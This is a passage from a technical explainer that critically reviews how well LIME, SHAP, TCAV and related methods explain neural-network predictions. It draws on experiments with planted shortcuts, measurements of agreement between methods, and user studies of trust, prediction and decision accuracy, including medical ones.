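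Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room in view, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar disagreements between the collections when they used two other methods. One method explained the class "hockey arena" with the concepts grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used ADE20k, but with plaything and road when it used Pascal. The other labels single neurons with concepts, and about half of the 123 neurons they compared got very different labels from the two collections.

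In the bird tests, Schnoor and colleagues found the same problem within a single collection. Some attributes are common in certain species, so a CAV for an attribute partly represents those species. When they measured error against a direction that gave each species equal weight, the error of some smooth scores rose slightly as they added examples. The extra examples reduced the random error, which made the mismatch between the two directions easier to see.

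Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using example images that resemble the network's training data. To check the resemblance, the analyst replaces the network's last layer with a new one, trained on the example images to reproduce the network's own predictions, and measures how often the new predictions match the originals. They matched 64% of the time for Pascal and 76% for ADE20k, compared with 89% for a bird classifier tested on pictures much like its training data. The researchers tested TCAV on only one network, so the size of the effect on others is uncertain.

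### How many examples and repetitions

Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a number of runs chosen for one network or layer may not suit another. An analyst can start with about 30 runs and divide the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of runs to get the standard error of the average. A standard error of 0.02 would take about 4 runs for the image scores above (standard deviation 0.04), about 56 for the text scores with logistic regression (0.15), and about 256 for the income data (0.32). In the worst case, where half the runs score 0 and half score 1, it would take 625 runs, and the 500 runs used by Kim and colleagues would give a standard error of about 0.022.

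Sixty random images per run is a reasonable minimum, because using fewer pulls the scores closer to 0.5. If repeating the analysis with twice as many random images moves the average score further from 0.5, the original batches were too small.

Adding random images reduces only part of a CAV's variance, because the rest comes from the concept images. With 60 concept images, 60 random ones and equal variation in both sets, each set contributes half of the variance. Ten times as many random images would cut the total by 45%, and adding even more could never cut it by more than half. Repeated runs do not reveal the half that comes from the concept images, because those images are the same every time. To measure it, the analyst must also vary the concept images, for example by leaving out a different random third in each run. Wenkmann and Garreau found that larger concept sets made the CAVs more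 stable for images, tables, text and CLIP, though the scores improved less regularly.

None of these repetitions tests whether the score depends on the source of the pictures. To test that, the analyst needs a second, independently collected concept set and should report both scores. If stripes score 0.8 with photographs of clothing and 0.5 with photographs of animals, averaging them to 0.65 would hide the difference.

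## Do the numbers reflect what the model uses?

LIME and TCAV can identify what a model uses when the model is simple or the test has only a few possible answers. The evidence for complex models is weaker. LIME's surrogate often fits neural networks poorly, and even a surrogate that fits well can give the wrong reasons. Concept activation vectors can assign importance to a concept the network never learned, and TCAV can reveal a shortcut only if someone thinks to test for it.

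### Testing an explanation without knowing the answer

The simplest test of faithfulness uses a model that people can read. If a decision tree classifies a review by checking four words, a researcher knows which words the explanation should list. But people need explanations for models they can't read, and a method that works on a small tree may still fail on a large neural network.

For a complex model, a researcher can plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a hospital tag on every X-ray of one class, and see whether the explanation mentions it. The researcher must first confirm that the network relies on the tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, add the tag to images that lack it and that the network assigns to other classes:

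$$\text{spurious score} = \frac{\text{images that switch to the tagged class}}{\text{images that received the tag}}$$

If 180 of 200 X-rays switch, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as reliant on a shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut they tested. A planted tag is usually cleaner and stronger than a shortcut that arises by accident, so the test may be too easy. It also checks only one of the network's reasons, so nobody knows whether the rest of the explanation is correct.

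Deletion requires no special model. The researcher removes the features the explanation names and runs the model again to see whether the score changes. But suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has either a high income or large savings. For an applicant with both, removing only one doesn't change the decision, although the model uses both. Deletion also produces unnatural inputs, so a score may fall because a grey patch confuses the network, regardless of what part of the image it covers.

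Researchers can avoid the confusion by retraining the model on the altered data. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) describe a test called "remove and retrain", which compares models trained with and without the features that an explanation ranks highest. They object that people who use explanations often have no access to the underlying model. The retrained model may also rely on different features. If a network recognises wolves by the snow around them, a new network trained on pictures without snow would have to learn the shape of the animal. It might be just as accurate, which would make snow look unimportant even though the original network relied on it.

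### Finding ten words

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose reasons they knew. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions to tell positive reviews of books and DVDs from negative ones, and limited each model to at most ten words for any review. They then measured recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{words the model used that LIME also listed}}{\text{words the model used}}$$

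LIME's average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler procedure removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. It did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words in a small model. But recall doesn't penalize LIME for listing irrelevant words. LIME could list ten words, which was the most any of the models could use. If a model used four words and LIME listed those four and six irrelevant ones, recall would still be 100%. It would also be 100% if every weight had the wrong sign.

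The result is only weak evidence about complex models. If a network uses 300 words, even a perfect list of ten has a recall of only 3%. The effect of one word may also depend on others. Decision trees combine words too, but the test measured only whether LIME found the words a tree used, not whether it described how the tree combined them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The small models also took words as inputs, the same units that LIME uses, whereas an image network takes pixels, which a patch summarizes only roughly.

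Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a deletion test on models whose reasons they did not know, including a random forest of 1,000 trees. They declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and checked whether removing them changed the model's prediction. They then checked whether LIME's surrogate also changed its prediction when they removed the untrustworthy features that appeared in the explanation. LIME scored higher than the three alternatives for every model. This test is more relevant to complex models than the recall test. However, LIME had fitted the surrogate to texts with words removed, which is the same kind of change the test made, so a high score is mainly evidence that the surrogate had good local fidelity.

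### The models that LIME fits badly

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, built LEAF, a software tool that scores LIME and SHAP explanations for tables. It measures local fidelity by comparing the classes that the surrogate and the model predict for points around the input. It also measures local concordance, which concerns only the input itself:

$$\text{concordance} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - |f(x) - g(x)|\bigr)$$

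Here f(x) is the model's score and g(x) is the score of the surrogate when it uses only the features shown to the user.

In one example, a random forest gave a 0.72 probability that a person was a frequent caffeine user. LIME's four-feature explanations had an average concordance of 0.78, so the surrogate was typically off from the model's score by about 0.22. An error that large could move the surrogate's score from 0.72 to 0.50, the boundary between the two classes. SHAP's explanation, cut to its four largest values, added up to 0.67 and had a concordance of about 0.95. SHAP guarantees an exact match only if the user sees every feature.

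Amparore and colleagues repeated the analysis with six types of model trained on the same data. LIME achieved high local fidelity only for the linear model, the logistic regression and the random forest. For the neural network and the support vector machine, which most needed explaining, fidelity was very poor with both LIME and SHAP, and showing more features hardly helped. These two were also the most accurate models, at 90% and 93%. The linear model and the logistic regression, whose coefficients people could have read for themselves, were right less than 60% of the time.

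LEAF includes another test that comes closer to faithfulness. It uses the surrogate to find the smallest change that should bring the input to the boundary between the classes, makes that change, and runs the model:

$$\text{prescriptivity} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|f(x') - g(x')|}{0.5}\right)$$

For a fictional 49-year-old smoker, a neural network predicted a heart risk of 0.81. Amparore and colleagues changed the three features that SHAP ranked highest, for example lowering her systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5. They chose the changes so that g(x′) is 0.5 for the changed input x′. The network's own prediction for x′ fell to about 0.49, which gives a prescriptivity of about 0.98.

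They chose that patient because the explanation worked well for her. On the caffeine data, both LIME and SHAP had poor prescriptivity for the neural network, the support vector machine and a model that copies the labels of the nearest cases. The changed input can also be a combination of values that no person could have. Even when the test succeeds, it shows only how to change the prediction, which may not make the patient healthier.

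### When explanations disagree

LIME and SHAP did not agree on the four most important features in the caffeine example. Krishna and colleagues studied how common such disagreements are, using LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and four methods based on gradients. One of their measures is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations A and B have in common:

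$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Two top-five lists that share three features score 0.6. For rank agreement, a shared feature counts only if it has the same position in both lists, so if just one of the three does, rank agreement is 0.2.

The methods disagreed more about text than about tables. Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest for a neural network that sorts news sentences by topic. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, which means that they put about one word or fewer in the same position on average. On tables, disagreement was generally at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression. For photographs, agreement depended on which methods were compared. LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85 when both used the same patches.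 But the gradient methods, which rank single pixels, disagreed strongly. Two of them had a rank correlation of 0.001, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Two explanations can disagree even when both are faithful to the model. In the earlier income example, for an applicant who earned 38,000, LIME gave a weight of zero and SHAP gave 0.04, and both were correct because the methods measure different things. Agreement is also weak evidence that explanations are faithful, since two methods can share a flaw. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide patches and record the effect on the score, so if hiding patches makes the network behave abnormally, both can be wrong in the same way.

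Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 (84%) said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Twenty-four of the 25 said that the importance values of different methods were not directly comparable, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

In a separate online study, 25 participants saw pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on the records of criminal defendants, and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In about a third of the responses, participants chose a method for its theory or because it was newer, and in another third they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide for finding shortcuts, because if a network relies on a hospital tag, the correct explanation will look strange and a participant who prefers the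 sensible one will choose wrongly.

Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them resolved these with personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, five described no way of resolving them, and two said they would compare the explanations with a measure such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues combine the first two groups into a figure of 86%, which sounds more precise than 12 people out of 14 can justify.

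### A better fit

Choosing an explanation method by local fidelity tends to favour LIME. Amparore and colleagues point out that LIME fits its surrogate by minimising errors on a sampled neighbourhood, and local fidelity measures errors on the same kind of neighbourhood. In the caffeine example, LIME scored 0.76 for local fidelity and SHAP scored 0.38, but SHAP was not designed to fit those points.

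New methods can do much better than LIME on this measure. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) proposes HF-LIME, which draws samples from a ball around the input, whereas LIME draws them widely and gives the distant ones less weight. HF-LIME also replaces the linear surrogate with one made of hinge functions. An example, with income in thousands, is max(0, income − 30), which is zero up to an income of 30,000 and rises steadily after that. Adding several hinges together lets the surrogate follow a curve.

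Shrestha and colleagues measured the error on 50,000 new samples from the ball:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2}$$

Here m is the number of samples, and f and g are the model's and the surrogate's scores for sample z_i. Across five data sets, three types of model and a range of kernel widths, HF-LIME's error was 65% lower than LIME's on average. It was also 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier variant that draws samples from a ball but keeps a linear surrogate. These are the errors for a data set about wine, at LIME's default kernel width:

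| Model | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, a simple probability model | 0.652 | 0.303 | 0.245 |
| Random forest | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| Neural network | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |

LIME's error of 0.652 is a reason to doubt the comparison. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a surrogate that always output 0.5 could never have an error above 0.5. LIME probably did worse because Shrestha and colleagues drew the test points from the ball used to train HF-LIME and LEMON, while LIME was trained on a different distribution. The gap between HF-LIME and LEMON is better evidence because both use the ball. It suggests that the hinges improve the fit, although an error of 0.202 for the neural network is still large.

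### Why a good fit can give the wrong reasons

Local fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's, not which inputs the model used to produce them. The choice of samples determines whether the surrogate can separate the effects of different inputs.

In the earlier bank example, income and address changed together in every sample, so a surrogate based on income matched the model perfectly, even though the model used only the address.

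Default LIME avoids this mistake by drawing each column separately, but this makes some of its rows impossible. If a loan model gives a score of zero to anyone whose years in the job exceed their age, LIME may give age a sizeable weight, even though that rule never affects a real applicant. Amparore and colleagues also warn that models may behave unreliably on samples unlike real data. An analyst therefore has to choose between realistic samples, which make it hard to separate features that go together, and independent samples, which can trigger behaviour that no real case would.

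The same confusion can arise when one patch of an image contains two features. If a patch of an X-ray includes both a hospital tag and the edge of a bone, and the network relies on the tag, LIME may correctly mark the patch as important. A doctor who sees the highlighted patch may still wrongly conclude that the network used the bone.

More flexible surrogates add another difficulty because they must be converted back into a weight for each feature. Shrestha and colleagues define each hinge's contribution as its coefficient. A hinge that starts at an income of 60,000 is zero for an applicant who earns 30,000, so it adds nothing to that applicant's score, but its coefficient still counts in full. HF-LIME could therefore match the model perfectly around this applicant and still give income a misleading weight.

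### Captions and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV with a planted shortcut. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, every cab picture carried the word "cab". With 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the correct one. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption, or do both.

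To find out whether each network relied on the objects or the captions, Kim and colleagues measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. Accuracy should stay high if the network recognised objects and be low if it depended on captions. They then made CAVs for the objects from each class's pictures, and CAVs for the captions from pictures in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

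The TCAV scores followed the accuracy closely. All four networks recognised cabs without captions, and the image concept had a high score for cabs in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became noisier, and so did the score for the image concept.

This result is encouraging because TCAV could have failed the test. But accuracy without captions is only an approximate measure of what a network uses, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. It shows what the network can do when the caption is missing, but a network that recognises cucumbers perfectly well might still rely on the caption when both are present. A researcher could test this by putting the word "cab" on a picture of a cucumber and seeing which class the network chose. The experiment also compared only two explanations, object and caption, which look nothing alike, and Kim and colleagues knew in advance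 that these were the right ones to test.

### An artifact the network had never seen

Concepts that often appear together are a harder test because of the entanglement described earlier. *ICON decomposition* reports several experiments on networks that classify photographs of skin lesions. For one network, the researchers inserted a microscope-lens artifact into 40% of the melanoma training photographs, and the network learned to use the artifact as a shortcut.

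They then audited this network for a timestamp. No training photograph contained one, so the network could not have learned to rely on it, and the timestamp's importance should have been zero. In the audit photographs, however, the researchers raised the correlation between the timestamp and the microscope artifact from 0.32 to 0.95.

The network stayed the same, but the importance that the classic CAV method gave to the timestamp ranged from 0.5% to 11% across audit sets. A version that computes the vector from covariances instead of a classifier was steadier but stayed at about 9%. These percentages are shares of the total importance of nine artifacts and nine classes, so an equal share would be 5.6%. An auditor using the classic method could have concluded from one set of photographs that the timestamp hardly mattered, and from a similar set that it mattered about twice as much as the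 average concept.

A network trained without any artificial artifacts gave similar results. When the researchers audited it for the microscope artifact, both CAV methods still assigned the artifact considerable importance. An importance score built on CAVs can therefore depend on which concepts happen to appear together in the audit data. These figures are not TCAV scores, so they do not show how much a TCAV score would have changed.

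The researchers' own method, ICON, assigned the unlearned artifact less than 1% in both tests. It considers all the concepts and class labels together and divides up the variation in a layer's activations. Roughly, if the microscope explains 30% of the variation, the timestamp explains 27%, and the two together explain 31%, ICON assigns 30% to the microscope and the remaining 1% to the timestamp. In practice, it first finds combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of activations, then applies this rule within each combination and adds up the results. It reports the variation that the concepts and classes cannot explain as a separate share.

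This rule suits a test in which the correct answer for the timestamp is zero. If a network relied on two correlated concepts, ICON could give the weaker one too little importance. The researchers also designed both the method and the tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Their simulation is somewhat reassuring because they knew the importance of every concept in it. They measured error on a scale from 0, for an exact match, to 1. In the layer before the output, ICON's error was 0.22, which means it still assigned roughly a fifth of the importance wrongly. The best of seven alternatives had an error of 0.39.

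### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In most audits, nobody knows in advance which artifact to look for. Adebayo and colleagues examined this case with three planted shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Their networks estimated age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. The researchers tested TCAV and four gradient methods that show how much each pixel matters, but they did not test LIME.

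The gradient methods could find a visible shortcut, but they also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical. The table shows the average scores for pictures of dogs with a tag.

| Method | Network that relied on the tag | Network that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
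| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An auditor could hardly use these maps to tell the two networks apart. With the plain gradient, the tag stood out slightly more in the network that ignored it. The difference was clearer for X-rays of hands, where the integrated gradients score was 0.67 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.46 for the one that did not.

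TCAV did better when the auditor already suspected the shortcut. When the list of concepts included the tag or the stripes, the scores showed that the faulty network relied on them, and TCAV raised fewer false alarms about the normal network. But it struggled to detect the blur, even when Adebayo and colleagues tested for it directly.

They then compared the scores of the faulty and normal networks on ordinary concepts alone, as an auditor who did not suspect a shortcut would have to do. A statistical test found no difference for any of the shortcuts. This does not prove that there was none, but an auditor with only those scores would have had no warning. In a study with 200 participants, people who did not know about the possible shortcuts did not reliably reject the faulty models with any of the explanations.

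LIME might do better in one respect, because nobody has to name a feature before LIME can give it a weight. In the newsgroup example, "Posting" appeared in the explanation although nobody had suspected it. But the shortcut has to be in the input the analyst explains. If an X-ray has no tag, LIME can't show that the network would respond to one. Blur would probably be hard to detect too, because the software hides a patch by filling it with its average colour, and a blurred patch already looks much like that.

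The user must also recognise the shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to review data. Each was twice as common in one class as in the other during training, but not in the final test. A simulated user then chose between two random forests with nearly equal validation accuracy, and picked the better one more often with LIME than with the procedure that removes words one at a time. However, the simulation assumed that the user would recognise every artificial feature in an explanation. A real auditor might see a scanner setting in the list and think it medically relevant.

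ICON's unexplained share can at least indicate that something is missing. For a network that predicts age from brain scans, the 30 listed concepts and age itself left about 22% of the variation in the predictions unexplained. The missing part could be an unsuspected shortcut or a known concept that the network represents non-linearly, and ICON does not distinguish between them.

### Errors that LIME and TCAV share

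LIME and TCAV work differently, but several of their errors have the same causes.

| Cause | Effect on LIME | Effect on TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Two things occur together | Features that change together, or share a patch, can take each other's credit | The CAV for one concept can carry the other |
| The real reason is not among the options | A property of the whole image, such as its tone, has no patch of its own | Nobody has proposed the concept |
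| An effect changes direction from case to case | Opposite effects cancel in a single coefficient | Opposite effects give a score near 0.5, as a random CAV would |
| The usual quality check measures something else | R-squared can be high | The classifier can be accurate and the t-test significant |

Agreement between LIME and TCAV is weak evidence that the network uses the feature they both identify. If snow and wolves always appear together, an image patch may contain both, and so may the example images for the concept "wolf". Both methods could then attribute the prediction to the wolf while the network relies on the snow.

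Once an auditor suspects a particular shortcut, a direct test is usually better evidence than either method. To test whether the network relies on a hospital tag, the auditor can paste the tag onto X-rays and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to calculate the spurious score. The pasted tag has to look like the real ones, or the network may not respond to it.

Other properties, such as a person's sex, cannot be pasted into an image. ICON's results suggested that a network trained to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans was mostly detecting sex, which was correlated with binge drinking in the data. To check this, the researchers retrained the network on a sample without that correlation. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%; guessing would give 50%. This supports the explanation, although the smaller training sample may account for part of the drop.

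## Do people judge models better with these explanations?

LIME has helped people spot planted flaws in a classifier, and in one small experiment it helped them predict a model's output for a row of a table. The same experiment found no clear benefit for film reviews. Concept explanations have sometimes led to better decisions, but no participant in the experiments below saw a TCAV score. In medicine, explanations often raise doctors' confidence but don't always improve their accuracy.

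These experiments measure three outcomes. Trust is how far people say they would rely on a model. Prediction is whether they can tell what the model will output for a new input. Decision quality is how often their final answer is right with the model's help. Suppose a loan model rejects every applicant from one district. An accurate explanation would let a loan officer predict those rejections, trust the model less and overrule it. A misleading explanation that named income instead might make the officer trust the model more and repeat its mistakes. In an experiment that measured only trust, the misleading explanation would look better.

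Researchers also record reliance, which is whether people follow the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, lists over-reliance (following the model when it is wrong) separately from under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right).

### LIME's own experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people. In two of them, they used the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". They also trained a second version on data from which they had removed many of the misleading words by hand.

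| Classifier | Accuracy on the original test data | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the original test data would choose the worse classifier. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six documents, with at most six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world.

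People picked the cleaned classifier fairly reliably with either kind of explanation, though they did better with LIME than with the procedure that removes words one at a time. Almost any list of influential words may therefore be enough to expose a flaw this obvious. No participants saw the documents and predictions without explanations, but Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data and missed the problem. This suggests that the word lists helped.

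In the second experiment, participants tried to repair the original classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier for each person, showed each of the ten new classifiers to five new people, and repeated the process once more, ending with 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the new web pages, which no participant had seen, rose substantially. Each person spent 3.6 minutes on a round, so three rounds took about 11 minutes. With SP-LIME, people removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds, and at least half of the participants chose 174 of them.

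This result is more convincing because people produced a better model instead of just giving an opinion about one. It still doesn't show how much of the improvement came from LIME, since people given a plain list of the words most typical of each class might also have crossed out "Posting".

### Wolves, huskies and snow

For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions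 again.

| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no control group. Twelve students had already thought of snow before they saw any explanations. The students also got a second look at the photographs, and being asked the same question twice may have hinted that their first answer was incomplete. A group that saw the photographs twice without explanations would have shown how much of the change was due to LIME.

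The experiment also contained no good classifier, so it can't show whether LIME helps people tell good models from bad ones or simply makes them more suspicious. In all three experiments, the flaw was easy to recognise once someone pointed to it, such as a classifier using snow to identify a wolf. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues described earlier, people who were not warned about a planted shortcut did not reliably reject the faulty model.

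In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues repeated the wolf and husky task and added the control groups it had lacked. They recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk for this and two other tasks, and kept about 240 per task after screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new photographs shown without explanations. Half the network's predictions were wrong, so people who simply named the animal would do no better than chance.

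One group saw no explanations while studying. Another saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture and had nothing to do with the network. Six more groups each saw maps from a real explanation method. LIME was not tested, but one of the methods was occlusion, which is similar because it covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the network's output in the last test.

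| Map shown while studying | Wolf or husky | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated to the network | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

For wolves and huskies, the three real methods in the table gave a clear benefit across all three tests. This supports the original LIME result and rules out the possibility that people did better only because a coloured map, whatever it showed, made them pay more attention. The benefit was smaller for leaves. For foxes, where Colin and colleagues had picked two species that the network often confused, none of the six methods helped.

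Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed for foxes because they show which parts of an image the network uses but not what it detects there. If a map highlights the ears of both species, a person still doesn't know whether the network responds to their length, shape or colour. LIME's patches have the same limitation. A concept such as "long ears" could supply the missing information, but the paper describes an earlier experiment with synthetic images in which concept explanations did not help people identify the features that biased a model.

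A map can be faithful but too hard to read. The maps that scored higher on a deletion test of faithfulness were, if anything, slightly less useful to people.

### Predicting a model from LIME weights

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested LIME and four other methods. They asked 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

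The study used two kinds of test. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with the network's prediction and predicted its output for an edited version, first without explanations and then with them. The network's correct and incorrect predictions were equally common, so knowing the right answer to the original question didn't help.

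| Data | Average accuracy before any explanation | Change with LIME | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census table | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 point | −8.6 to +10.6 |

No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice could account for some of LIME's gain on the tabular data. It is unlikely to account for all of the gain, because the four other methods gave gains of only 0.3 to 5.3 points on the same data, none of them statistically significant. Chance is a more serious worry, because Hase and Bansal compared ten combinations of method and data. The LIME result has a p-value of 0.014. If none of the methods worked and the ten tests were independent, at least one result this strong would turn up about 13% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it rests on 179 answers from a handful of students, so somebody should repeat the test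 with more people.

One example from the study suggests why LIME did not help with reviews. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME's intercept was 0.91, and all five words in the explanation had weights smaller than 0.04, so no word seemed to matter much. Yet replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" changed the prediction to negative. A reader could not have foreseen this from the small weights, and LIME had no weight for "devoid" because it was not in the original review.

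Students may also have had trouble remembering the examples, since they could not look back at them during the forward test. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) criticises this design and alternates studying with testing to help people remember what they learn.

Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. LIME had the highest average rating for both the table (5.4) and the reviews (4.8), although it made no measurable difference to how well students predicted the network's output on reviews. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the network correctly. User ratings are therefore a poor way to find out whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do.

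### Better decisions with concepts

People can understand a model well and still make no better decisions with it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, measured decisions directly, with 705 participants across two studies. A concept bottleneck model first estimates which concepts are present in an input, then calculates its answer from those estimates alone. Its concepts are therefore certain to determine the prediction, unlike those in a TCAV analysis.

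In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people had to tell two species of sparrow apart, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The table shows how often people gave the right answer.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
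| Its answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the model's answer. Adding concepts raised accuracy by another two to four points, but none of these gains over the answer alone was statistically significant. The model would have scored 80% on its own, and the best groups were only slightly more accurate.

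The averages hide what happened when the model was wrong. If the model is right on a share p of the items, a person's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times A_{\text{right}} + (1-p) \times A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where A_right is the person's accuracy on items that the model gets right, and A_wrong is their accuracy on the rest. For emails that the model got wrong, people who saw concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. The overall figures then imply that both groups were right on about 87% of the other emails. The concepts helped people catch mistakes without making them doubt correct answers.

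The sparrow results did not follow this pattern. People who saw fixed concepts were right on 90% of the birds that the model got right, compared with 85% for those who saw only the model's answer. The overall figures imply that on the birds the model got wrong, both groups were right about half the time, compared with roughly 70% for people with no help. That drop was not statistically significant, but over-reliance on the model would produce such a drop.

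Of the 86 sparrow participants who could change the concepts, 56 did. They reached 86%, significantly better than participants who saw only the answer, though only just (p = 0.049). People who choose to change concepts may simply be more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving out participants who didn't change any concepts made no difference in the email study.

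Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups in either study. People who changed concepts gave the model a slightly lower rating than people who saw only the answer on one question, whether it could beat a human novice. A researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that the concepts did nothing or were slightly harmful.

### Doctors

Reviews of medical studies report mostly positive results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* finds that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies and did not change significantly in four.

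These counts probably overstate what the explanations achieved. In one of the studies, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad maps. If the lower figure is for doctors working alone, the AI's prediction may account for the whole gain. To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study needs a group that sees the prediction without the explanation. Bogani and colleagues point out that a 2025 study of concept bottleneck models with dermatology experts also lacked a comparison group without concepts.

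The type of explanation and the reader's experience both seem to matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Prinster and others in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the individual image than with explanations based on typical examples. LIME's explanations are of the first type. In a 2023 study by Gaube and others, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, and experts did not benefit significantly.

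*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) compared the decisions of 16 clinicians with and without a tool that makes predictions and shows which features mattered to them. The clinicians were significantly more confident with the tool, but not significantly more accurate. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. It also compared the whole tool with no tool, so the added confidence may have come from the predictions rather than the explanations.

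Much of the medical evidence on LIME concerns clinicians' confidence in models. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* cites a 2024 review of 52 articles on medical imaging, which concluded that LIME helped clinicians interpret models and made them more confident in the models' decisions. Greater confidence is useful only if those decisions are right. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Gynecological Cancers* notes that few studies in that field have tested whether LIME or SHAP improves trust, diagnostic accuracy or speed.

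### Confidence in wrong explanations

A misleading explanation can leave people as confident as a good one does. Kim and colleagues showed this with saliency maps in the TCAV paper. They used the networks trained on pictures with captions, and asked 50 people on Mechanical Turk whether a network relied more on the picture or the caption. In each of six tasks, each person looked at four pictures with their saliency maps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10 and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

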